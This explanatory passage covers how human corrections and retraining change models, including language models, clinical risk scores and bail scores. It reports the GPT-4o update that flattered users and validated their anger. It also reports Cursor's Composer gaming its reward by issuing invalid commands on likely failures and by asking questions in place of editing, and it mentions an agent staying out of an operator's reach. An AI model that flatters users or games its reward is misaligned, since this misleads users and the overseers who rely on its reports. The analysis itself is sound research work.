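*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports such side effects from one of the first large trials. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, on human preferences. It did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The paper called this loss an "alignment tax". The researchers greatly reduced it by mixing in updates on the original pretraining text, and people liked the resulting answers just as much.

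In the same year, Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found little sign of a tax. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported that preference training improved performance on almost all the language tests they ran and was compatible with training in specialised skills such as programming. They also updated the reward model and the chat model every week with fresh human judgements, making this a self-learning system with people in the loop. The gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the chat model's divergence from the original model, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence.

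Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer. The extra training on reasoning that produces them can weaken their refusals of harmful requests. *Safety Tax* (2025) measured how adding safety training to restore these refusals affects reasoning accuracy. Training on one set of safety examples, SafeChain, reduced average accuracy by 7.09%. Training on another, DirectRefusal, reduced it by 30.91% but restored safety more effectively.

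A difference of that size between two sets of examples suggests that much of the damage comes from how developers correct the model. *STAR-1* (2025), which trains reasoning models on only 1,000 safety examples, found that the examples need to include reasoning as well as answers. With answers alone, performance dropped by 36.2% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters (learned numbers), by 14.1% in one with 7 billion and by 5.1% in one with 8 billion. For ordinary chat models, examples with answers alone worked better. Corrections seem to do the least damage when they look like the model's usual output.

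Safety training can interfere with a model's abilities, and the reverse also happens. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews studies in which training on reasoning severely damaged safety. Any later round of training may partly overwrite what an earlier round taught, whether or not the later round is a human correction. In one remedy the paper reviews, the developer freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning and trains the rest for safety.

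*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score from before safety training to after it, so there is no tax if the score holds steady or rises. Its method aims to preserve general ability by selecting safety examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding answers that a program can check. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that existing studies measure different aspects of the trade-off under different conditions. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together in each case rather than assuming that a loss is unavoidable. This is a fair reading of the evidence, since results range from a gain on nearly every test to the loss of almost a third of reasoning accuracy.

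### Calibration after correction

Post-training has reduced calibration more consistently. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) stated that post-training had made the model more factual. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the same report as evidence that such training damages calibration even when accuracy improves.

An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose that, on a large group of questions it cannot tell apart, a model gives one kind of answer with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. These kinds are right 70% and 30% of the time, so the model is calibrated. The developer then trains it with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average rewards are 0.7 and 0.3, and with β at 0.25 the formula raises the probability of the first kind of answer from 0.7 to 0.92. The model's sampled answers are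 now right 67% of the time instead of 58%, but the model is no longer calibrated, because the first kind of answer is still right only 70% of the time.

Pretraining tends to bring a base model's probabilities into line with how often its answers are right, according to Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. If a model put 70% on answers that were right 60% of the time, lowering the 70% would reduce its prediction error, and they argue that pretraining rarely misses such an easy improvement. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of error measure, but reward-based training does not.

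To test this, they drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In over 650 experiments, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including small ones. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, and typically overconfident. The most direct comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO, which was clearly miscalibrated.

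Reasoning before answering also made base models less calibrated on mathematics, but in the opposite direction from preference training. The models became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but they gave it less often than its accuracy warranted.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six recent models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They measured confidence by the probability each model assigned to each answer option as its next token, rather than by asking the model how confident it was. They sorted these probabilities into ten bands, found the gap in each band between the average probability and the share of correct answers, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands that contained more probabilities. The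 table gives this calibration error in percentage points. The post-trained models were tested in their usual chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 13.7 |
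| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 24.5 |

All six models became more accurate but worse calibrated. Calibration worsened by amounts ranging from about 5 points for the larger Llama to about 36 for the smaller Gemma, so the effect depends heavily on the companies' training methods or on the models themselves. Because the comparison covers all of post-training, it cannot separate the effect of human preferences from that of the other stages.

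Some of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have written the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer as the model's own instead of the user's, the model's confidence in it rose by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on how they asked. A developer can therefore recover some calibration without retraining by presenting the model's answer to it as the user's.

Developers can also train for calibration directly. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses DPO on pairs of answers that make the same claims and differ only in confidence, so that training favours lower confidence in wrong claims and higher confidence in right ones. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) rewards a model according to its own token-level confidence and reports better calibration with no loss of accuracy on mathematics and multiple-choice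 questions. Models that started out poorly calibrated improved on both. The researchers were testing their own methods, but the results are enough to show that preference training need not damage calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* attributes the usual damage to how developers test models, since most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, and so reward a confident guess.

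The loss matters for later overrides because a person who cannot check every answer has to choose which ones to check, and an overconfident model makes that choice harder.

### Fewer different answers

Preference training also tends to make a model's answers more alike. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarises an early comparison by Kirk and colleagues, which found that models trained with RLHF gave less varied answers than models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. The review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports the same loss of variety, but also that RLHF models are better at handling prompts unlike those in their training.

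*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss of variety in Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. The study draws 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The "Think" version reasons before it answers, and the "Instruct" version answers directly. The table shows the average change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

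| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |

The largest loss of diversity came from imitation, before any training on preferences. Karouzos and colleagues link it to Think's training examples, which came from only two other models. Instruct started from the already narrowed Think model and regained some diversity from examples with more sources, then lost much of it again during DPO. For a third version, the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without the other stages. This version kept 93% of the base model's diversity but solved only 50–61% of problems on a test of school mathematics, compared with 93% for Think.

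Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To find out how much, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. The narrowing of correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the loss on one programming test, 57–64% on the mathematics tests, and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. For stories, where nothing counts as an error, diversity fell by 63%, yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

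In the mathematics tests, training mostly made the model reliable at problems it could already solve now and then. The base model solved 56% of the school problems at the first attempt, but like the trained versions, it solved nearly all of them at least once in 16 attempts. Choosing the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's score by 24% and Think's by 0.4%, because Think's answers were nearly all the same. Karouzos and colleagues also cite work in which base models overtook models trained on checkable rewards once both had many attempts. This kind of training may therefore make a model less likely to find a rare solution over many attempts, even as it raises the score on a single attempt.

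A narrow model is also harder to check by asking it the same question again. On questions built around popular misconceptions, taking the most common answer gave worse results than taking the first answer for every model, because the misconception was the answer it gave most often. Raising the temperature doesn't recover the lost variety, according to other work that Karouzos and colleagues cite.

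### Editing a single fact

A developer who wants to correct one wrong fact can try to avoid these broad effects by editing the model's parameters directly. In the simplest account of model editing, a layer of the network turns a pattern of numbers representing a subject, such as a country, into another pattern that leads to the answer, such as the name of its president. The developer changes the layer slightly so that the subject's pattern leads to the new answer. This also disturbs the layer's output for any other pattern, in proportion to that pattern's overlap with the edited one. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, two unrelated patterns typically overlap by about 3%, so one edit does little harm. But the combined disturbance grows roughly with the square root of the number of edits, so after 1,000 edits of similar size an unrelated fact has shifted by about as much as if someone had edited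 it deliberately. Editing methods can choose changes that disturb common patterns less, which postpones the problem. An edit can also be too narrow. The model may name the new president but still give the old president's husband when asked who the president is married to, because it stores the two facts separately.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Paid annotators are slow and expensive, but users of a popular service react to its answers all day. OpenAI used such reactions in an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

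OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

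The formula shows how adding a signal can do this even if the main one stays the same. Suppose 20% of the original model's answers to some prompt are flattering, the main signal scores them 0.5 lower than honest ones, and β is 0.25. Training on the main signal alone reduces flattery to about 3%. Now suppose users' thumbs score flattery 0.6 higher, and the developer gives each signal half the weight. The combined reward favours flattery by 0.05, and its share rises to 23%, above where it started. (The numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its weights.)

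OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. The trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and because the model had just been trained to get good ratings of this kind, the trial was poorly suited to revealing a fault in them.

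The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. The company first changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the problem without altering the model itself. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback worked because OpenAI had a recent, trusted version to restore, but restoring it did not change the incentive that had produced the fault. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good. In an earlier post, quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records whether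 someone liked an answer when they read it, which may be well before they learn whether the answer was good.

### Suggestions that programmers accept or reject

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion with one key or ignore it. Cursor trains the model on these decisions, so programmers correct it as they type. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains the training, and all its figures are Cursor's own.

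In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward on average by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. At a 40% chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns an average of 0.15, and at 10% it earns −0.15. Cursor's reward changes the model itself. An older approach, which Jain attributes to the rival product GitHub Copilot, leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate program to override it by hiding suggestions that score below 15%.

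The update rule needs suggestions made by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions to users. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to about 54. On these figures, the correction mainly taught the model when not to make a suggestion. This spares programmers distraction but is not evidence that the model writes better code.

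A high acceptance rate can be misleading. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects users' reactions, updates the model, checks the new version on its test suites and releases it. In a trial with users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Test suites can catch a general decline within one cycle, but evidence about rare faults takes far longer to gather, and by then users have a different version.

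During training, Composer twice learned to raise its reward without improving its work. In one case, Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so a failed task that ended in one carried no penalty. The model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Whether an example was discarded thus depended on the model's own action, which is the danger in discarding data that El Mhamdi and colleagues warned of. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures.

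In the second case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and asking a question instead of editing carried no risk. Composer asked more and more clarifying questions and edited much less often, until the company noticed and changed the reward. The agent in the two-state example behaved similarly when it settled on the action that kept it out of the operator's reach.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. Programmers can at least partly test that condition for code, because a bad edit tends to break something and they then remove it. GPT-4o's flattery gave no similar warning, because the users who tried the model liked it.

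## Hospital risk scores retrained on treated patients

The record of a doctor acting on a hospital risk score is harder to interpret than the record of a programmer rejecting a code suggestion, which shows what the programmer thought of it. If the score flags a patient and treatment prevents a heart attack, the hospital's data record that the patient had no heart attack. Statisticians who later refit the score on those data will count that outcome as evidence that the patient was at low risk.

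Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 similar patients a year, each with a 40% risk of a complication. Its risk score correctly estimates this, and doctors treat everyone who scores 30% or more. Treatment halves the risk, so 200 patients have the complication instead of 400. The hospital then retrains the score on these outcomes, and the new version puts similar patients' risk at 20%. That is below the threshold, so the next year's patients go untreated and 400 of them have the complication. Retraining on that year's outcomes brings the score back to 40%, and the cycle repeats.

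The hospital averages 300 complications a year, compared with 200 if it had never retrained the model. Each version fits its training data perfectly but is wrong by a factor of two in the year doctors use it. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help, because the outcomes already include the effect of treatment.

### Where repeated retraining leads

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this naive updating and analyse what happens when it is repeated. They divide time into epochs, such as years, each covering one round of scoring, treatment and outcomes. The score uses some patient details that are fixed, such as age, and others that can change, such as medication. The analyst fits the next score to patient details from before doctors respond to the current score and outcomes from after they respond, ignoring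 earlier epochs.

To isolate the feedback, Liley and colleagues assume that everything else goes well. The fit is perfect, each epoch brings new patients from the same population, and neither the disease nor the doctors' way of responding changes. A higher score always leads to more intervention, without sudden jumps, and more intervention lowers the risk. For a given kind of patient, each score then depends only on the previous one:

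new score = h(old score)

The function h falls as the old score rises, because a higher score prompts more treatment. For example, suppose the untreated risk is 0.4 and doctors respond to a score s by reducing the risk by a fraction s, so that h(s) = 0.4 × (1 − s). The first score is 0.4, and the next three are 0.24, 0.304 and 0.278. The scores approach 0.286, which is also the risk that remains when doctors respond to a score of 0.286. If doctors respond 2.5 times as strongly, a score of 0.4 leads them to eliminate the risk. The next version of the score is then 0, so nobody gets treatment, and the one after that is 0.4 again.

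Liley and colleagues prove that h leaves exactly one score unchanged. If the slope of h at that score is −1 or steeper, scores that start anywhere else never settle and end up alternating between two values. Scores do settle if, on average, small changes in the score change treatment only slightly and small changes in patients' details change the risk only slightly. The theorem does not cover the hospital with the 30% threshold, because its response jumps from no treatment to full treatment, but its scores also alternate between two values.

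Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. A settled score is performatively stable and calibrated, but it may leave patients worse off. In the example, the original score of 0.4 led to a complication rate of 24%, while the settled score leads to 28.6% because it prompts less treatment. The higher rate might be acceptable if treatment were costly or unpleasant, but Liley and colleagues show with a counterexample that the settled score does not always give the fewest bad outcomes for a given treatment budget.

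Naive updating can also make a better statistical method look worse. Liley and colleagues simulated a crude first score, which gave every patient one of two values, and a second score with the same mathematical form as the true risk. With no interventions, the first score had an average error of 0.124 and the second 0.056. When simulated doctors acted on the first score before analysts fitted the second, the second score's error was 0.197. A hospital that compared 0.124 with 0.197 would probably keep the crude score. The effect in a real hospital might be smaller, because the simulated doctors responded strongly, shifting one of the two risk factors by 1.4 to 1.8 standard deviations.

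The feedback can also hide a cause of illness. Suppose a score correctly identifies a drug as raising the risk of emergency admission, and doctors take high-scoring patients off it. Admissions fall, but the analyst's data still list those patients as taking the drug, so the refitted score underestimates the drug's danger.

### When a score looks accurate and does harm

Even a score that nobody retrains can mislead the people who monitor it. Hospitals often judge a score by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the score ranks a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a score can keep a high AUC while its use harms patients.

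One example is palliative radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, a hospital treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts shorter survival when a tumour grows faster, so the hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours. However, these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

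Suppose the two groups are equal in size. With radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. Without it, 60% and 20% do. While everyone gets treatment, the model's AUC is 0.60. Once the hospital follows the model, the AUC rises to 0.71 because the survival gap between the groups has widened. The measured accuracy improves even though 20 more patients in every 100 with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

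The proof covers a simple setting with one treatment and one patient feature with two values. The hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, the mix of patients stays the same, and the new rule treats one group but not the other. If the rule selects patients with a good predicted outcome, and treatment never makes that outcome less likely in either group, the AUC cannot fall. The rule harms a group if it withdraws a treatment that helped them or gives them one that makes them worse. Both conditions can hold no matter how accurate the model was on past data, so a good validation study does not rule out harm.

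In this setting, the same change in AUC can mean opposite things, depending on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now.

| Earlier policy | New rule | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | Treat patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everyone | Treat only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Treat patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
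| Treat everyone | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The hospital with the 30% threshold belongs in the top row if it treated no one before it had the score. Suppose its other patients have an untreated risk of 20%. Treatment lowers the flagged patients' risk to 20% as well, so the AUC falls to 0.5, no better than guessing. A manager who judged the score by its AUC might withdraw it, even though using it was halving complications among the flagged patients.

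A related theorem shows that if a score is calibrated both on historical data and after doctors start using it, then either it did not change who gets treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. A 40% risk score that leads to effective treatment must therefore become miscalibrated. Retraining can restore calibration, but the resulting lower score may no longer give doctors a reason to treat.

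Accuracy on past data also does not show how many events could be prevented by acting on a score. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) compares two models that each flag 100 of the 200 patients who will have the outcome. One flags patients who are too ill to respond to treatment, and the other flags patients who would respond. Both models identify half the cases, but treating the flagged patients can prevent many of those cases only with the second model.

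Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is to give the score to randomly chosen caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers don't have it.

### Measuring a score that keeps changing

Randomised trials can be too slow and expensive for a score that changes often. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues, 2025) therefore adapts regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above a treatment threshold with patients just below it. The usual version assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient. Retraining violates this assumption because each patient's outcome can change the scores of later patients. The new version calculates the score that each patient would have received under every earlier model and threshold, then compares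 patients with similar sets of scores.

In one simulation, a prevention programme had room for only 30% of patients, so the clinic adjusted its referral threshold after every 100 patients. The threshold rose from 10% to about 18%. At the final threshold, the method estimated that a referral increased attendance by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true figure of 24.7. The method requires the hospital to store its earlier models and assumes that treatment strictly follows the threshold, so doctors who override the score would weaken the comparison.

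*Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) used past records from two US academic medical centres to simulate model updates. Updates that added laboratory results caused the models to miss alerts. The study mainly used linear models, but boosted trees, which combine many small decision rules, also missed alerts after updates. Because the updates were simulated, the results show missed alerts but not harm to patients. The updates added new kinds of data, so the study does not measure the feedback that Liley and colleagues describe, but it does suggest that an update can cause missed alerts for other reasons.

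### Hold out, record or freeze

Liley and colleagues propose a hold-out group as one remedy. The hospital calculates no score for a random group of patients, doctors treat them on their own judgement, and analysts retrain the score only on that group. In the example, holding out 100 of the 1,000 patients leads to 40 complications in the group instead of 20, assuming that doctors would not treat them without the score. The hospital then has 220 complications a year, compared with an average of 300 under naive retraining.

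A smaller hold-out group causes fewer extra complications but gives a less reliable estimate. With 100 patients, there is about a 1.5% chance that fewer than 30% of them have the complication, which would push the retrained score below the threshold by luck. With 20 patients, the hold-out causes only 4 extra complications, but the chance of this error rises to about 13%. A real score covers many kinds of patients, and the hold-out needs enough of each.

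If the hospital records treatments and models their effect, it doesn't have to withhold the score from anyone. If analysts know that every flagged patient received a treatment that halves the risk, they can divide the observed 20% by 0.5 to recover the original 40%. But if they think the treatment reduces risk by only a quarter, they will calculate 27%, and the patients will fall below the threshold again. When every flagged patient gets the treatment, the hospital has no comparable untreated patients, so it has to get its estimate of the treatment's effect from elsewhere, such as a clinical trial.

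Good records are also hard to obtain. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, argue that most UK healthcare settings lack the digital systems to record these interventions. Even with such systems, it may be impossible to specify how much a score influenced a decision to operate.

Freezing the score prevents the feedback, and in the example it gives the best result, 200 complications a year, as long as nothing else changes. But patient populations and ordinary care change over time, which statisticians call drift. If better general care lowered the untreated risk to 25%, a frozen score would still put these patients' risk at 40%, and doctors would treat people whose true risk was below the threshold.

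The outcomes of treated patients may not reveal the problem. The complication rate would fall to 12.5%, but the same drop could occur if the untreated risk were still 40% and treatment had become more effective. Naive retraining in effect attributes every mismatch to drift. Liley and colleagues also suggest keeping the score fixed and updating the treatment rule, although the rule might then come under medical-device regulation.

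### The objection to a hold-out group

In a hold-out group, some patients bear a risk for the benefit of others, possibly without knowing it. Doctors have a duty to use an accurate score if one is available, and patients who knew the hospital could calculate one would reasonably expect to get it. Asking for consent would give patients a choice, but volunteers would probably differ from other patients, which would bias the retrained score.

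The usual justification for withholding a treatment in a clinical trial, that doctors are uncertain whether the treatment helps, does not apply either. If care guided by the score has already proved better, that uncertainty is gone, and if it has proved no better, the hospital has no reason to use the score.

Chislett and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the paper about naive updating, reply that every option has drawbacks. A score that is never updated becomes less accurate for everyone, while a naively updated score underestimates the risk of patients whom treatment has helped. Patients in a hold-out group can still receive every treatment, and their doctors lack only the risk score. A hospital system could also hold out whole hospitals or districts at random, so that doctors treat all their patients alike, but care would then differ between areas.

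The strength of this reply depends on what the score predicts, because hold-out groups are hardest to justify where a wrong score is most dangerous. SPARRA, a score used in Scotland, estimates the risk of an emergency admission over the next year, and family doctors consider it alongside much other information. Chislett and colleagues think withholding it would probably cause little immediate harm. The Epic Sepsis Model calculates hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff who may need to act at once. Chislett and colleagues regard a hold-out group for this model as a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent.

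The reply also holds only if a more accurate score benefits patients, and the radiotherapy example shows that it does not always do so. A hospital could test whether it does by comparing outcomes with and without the score, using a random hold-out group. The case for a hold-out group is therefore strongest when a score is new and nobody knows whether it helps.

### Approving updates in advance

Medical software can be locked, meaning it changes only when its maker releases a new version, or adaptive, meaning it keeps changing as it learns from new data. The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers seek advance approval for changes through a predetermined change control plan.

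The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device. The maker can then introduce the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. The guidance, issued in final form in August 2025, is not legally binding.

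The changes must be specific, verifiable and within the device's intended use, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The maker should state how often updates may occur and whether they apply everywhere or only locally. Plans can cover both automatic updates and those reviewed by a person, according to a National Law Review discussion of the December 2024 version of the guidance. However, an FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had authorised change control plans but no adaptive AI device, Healthcare Dive reported.

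A plan alone does not prevent naive updating. Suppose the maker of the score in the example has approval to retrain it every year and release the new version if it is better calibrated on the past year's patients. After the first year, the 20% version would pass because 20% of the treated patients had the complication, while the 40% version would appear to overestimate the risk by a factor of two. The maker would have followed the plan, and the next year's patients would go untreated. Testing both versions on a hold-out group would probably have prevented the change.

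Liley and colleagues warned that a 2019 FDA proposal was potentially seriously flawed for this reason. Van Amsterdam and colleagues wrote that the agency's later principles for change control plans seemed to focus mostly on monitoring predictive performance. Both criticisms predate the 2025 guidance. Makers can use its impact assessment to consider how an update will affect treatment, but a plan that measures only accuracy would still miss the problem.

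Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. These devices may pose new risks because their outputs vary and developers may keep adjusting them after release, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper does not change the agency's current expectations, and comments are due by 19 October 2026.

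The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). For devices that influence treatment, this monitoring would need to include patients' outcomes with and without the device, because accuracy can rise as outcomes worsen, or the reverse.

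## Judges and caseworkers who overrule a risk score

Hospitals and regulators decide whether a risk score stays in use, while judges and caseworkers decide many times a day whether to overrule one in an individual case. They often know something that the score leaves out, which can be a good reason to overrule it, provided they don't give that information too much weight.

### When to overrule a probability

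Suppose a score puts the probability that a defendant will miss his court date at 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. The judge then learns that his employer has promised to drive him to court. Among defendants with the same score, suppose a promise like this is six times as common for those who will appear as for those who won't. Bayes' rule divides the odds by this ratio, which measures the strength of the information:

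new odds = score's odds ÷ strength of the information

The new odds are 4 to 6, a probability of 0.4. If the judge detains people only when the probability is above 0.5, she should overrule the score and release him.

The right threshold for detention depends on how bad each mistake is. If a needless detention is as bad as a missed court date, the threshold is one half, and information against a score of 0.8 justifies an override only if its strength, measured as a likelihood ratio, is above 4. If a missed date were four times as bad as a needless detention, the threshold would fall to 0.2, and the strength would have to exceed 16.

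A judge who overrates her information can make things worse. Suppose the promise is only twice as common among defendants who appear. The odds of missing court are then 2 to 1, so 200 of every 300 such defendants will miss it. Following the score would detain 100 people needlessly, while overruling it would release 200 who don't appear. If the promise were six times as common among those who appear, 120 of the 300 would miss court, and overruling the score would cut the number of mistakes from 180 to 120.

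A judge can overrate information by counting it twice. A clean criminal record is a good sign, but if the score already includes it, it adds almost no information about a defendant who scored 0.8. The rule also assumes that the score is calibrated. If only 60% of defendants who score 0.8 miss court, the true odds of missing court are 1.5 to 1, and information with a strength of 2 is enough to justify an override.

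A judge may also have reason to overrule a risk score even when its probability is correct because, as with hospital scores, a high risk does not show that intervening would reduce it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) divides defendants into four groups: those who would not offend with or without cash bail, those who would offend either way, those who would offend only without bail, and those who would offend only with it. Bail prevents crime only in the third group.

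### Call workers who saw the wrong score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives its child-welfare hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 for most reports of possible abuse or neglect. The score estimates the risk of later events such as a child's removal from home, and the staff decide whether to send an investigator. If the removal score is 18 or higher, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and a call worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide not to investigate.

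After the county introduced the tool in August 2016, a technical fault set some of its inputs to zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. Nobody could ethically have arranged this as an experiment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used data on 11,802 reports to calculate the scores staff should have seen and compare them with the staff's decisions.

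The tool changed which reports the staff investigated. They investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after its introduction, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label. They did not always follow the label. They investigated 66% of the cases that carried it, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

Staff were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families offered services to more than half of those with understated scores and to 15% of the rest. This suggests that the call workers had good reason to be concerned.

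These call workers had two advantages. They could look up the correct records in the county's data system, and they had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. The staff still investigated most of the cases that were mistakenly labeled mandatory. Since the study mainly compares their decisions with the corrected score, it is good evidence that people can catch a malfunction but little evidence of whether they can improve on a tool that works.

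### Bail judges and a working score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines a tool that was working as intended. The paper covers 37,855 cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where 62 bail judges received a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain for each defendant. The judges overruled 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

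A judge can depart from a recommendation because she wants to release more or fewer people than the tool's designers did, or because she disagrees about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues isolated the disagreement about risk by holding the release rate fixed. If a judge released 83% of her defendants, they compared her results with those of releasing the 83% with the lowest scores. They measured misconduct, which meant that a released defendant missed court or was arrested again.

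When a defendant is detained, no one can observe what they would have done if released. The researchers dealt with this by using the court's rota, which in effect assigned cases to judges at random. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, and the most lenient judges released nearly all of theirs. The researchers compared misconduct rates across judges with different release rates, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate how often defendants would have committed misconduct if all had been released. They repeated this for the defendants below each of a series of score cut-offs.

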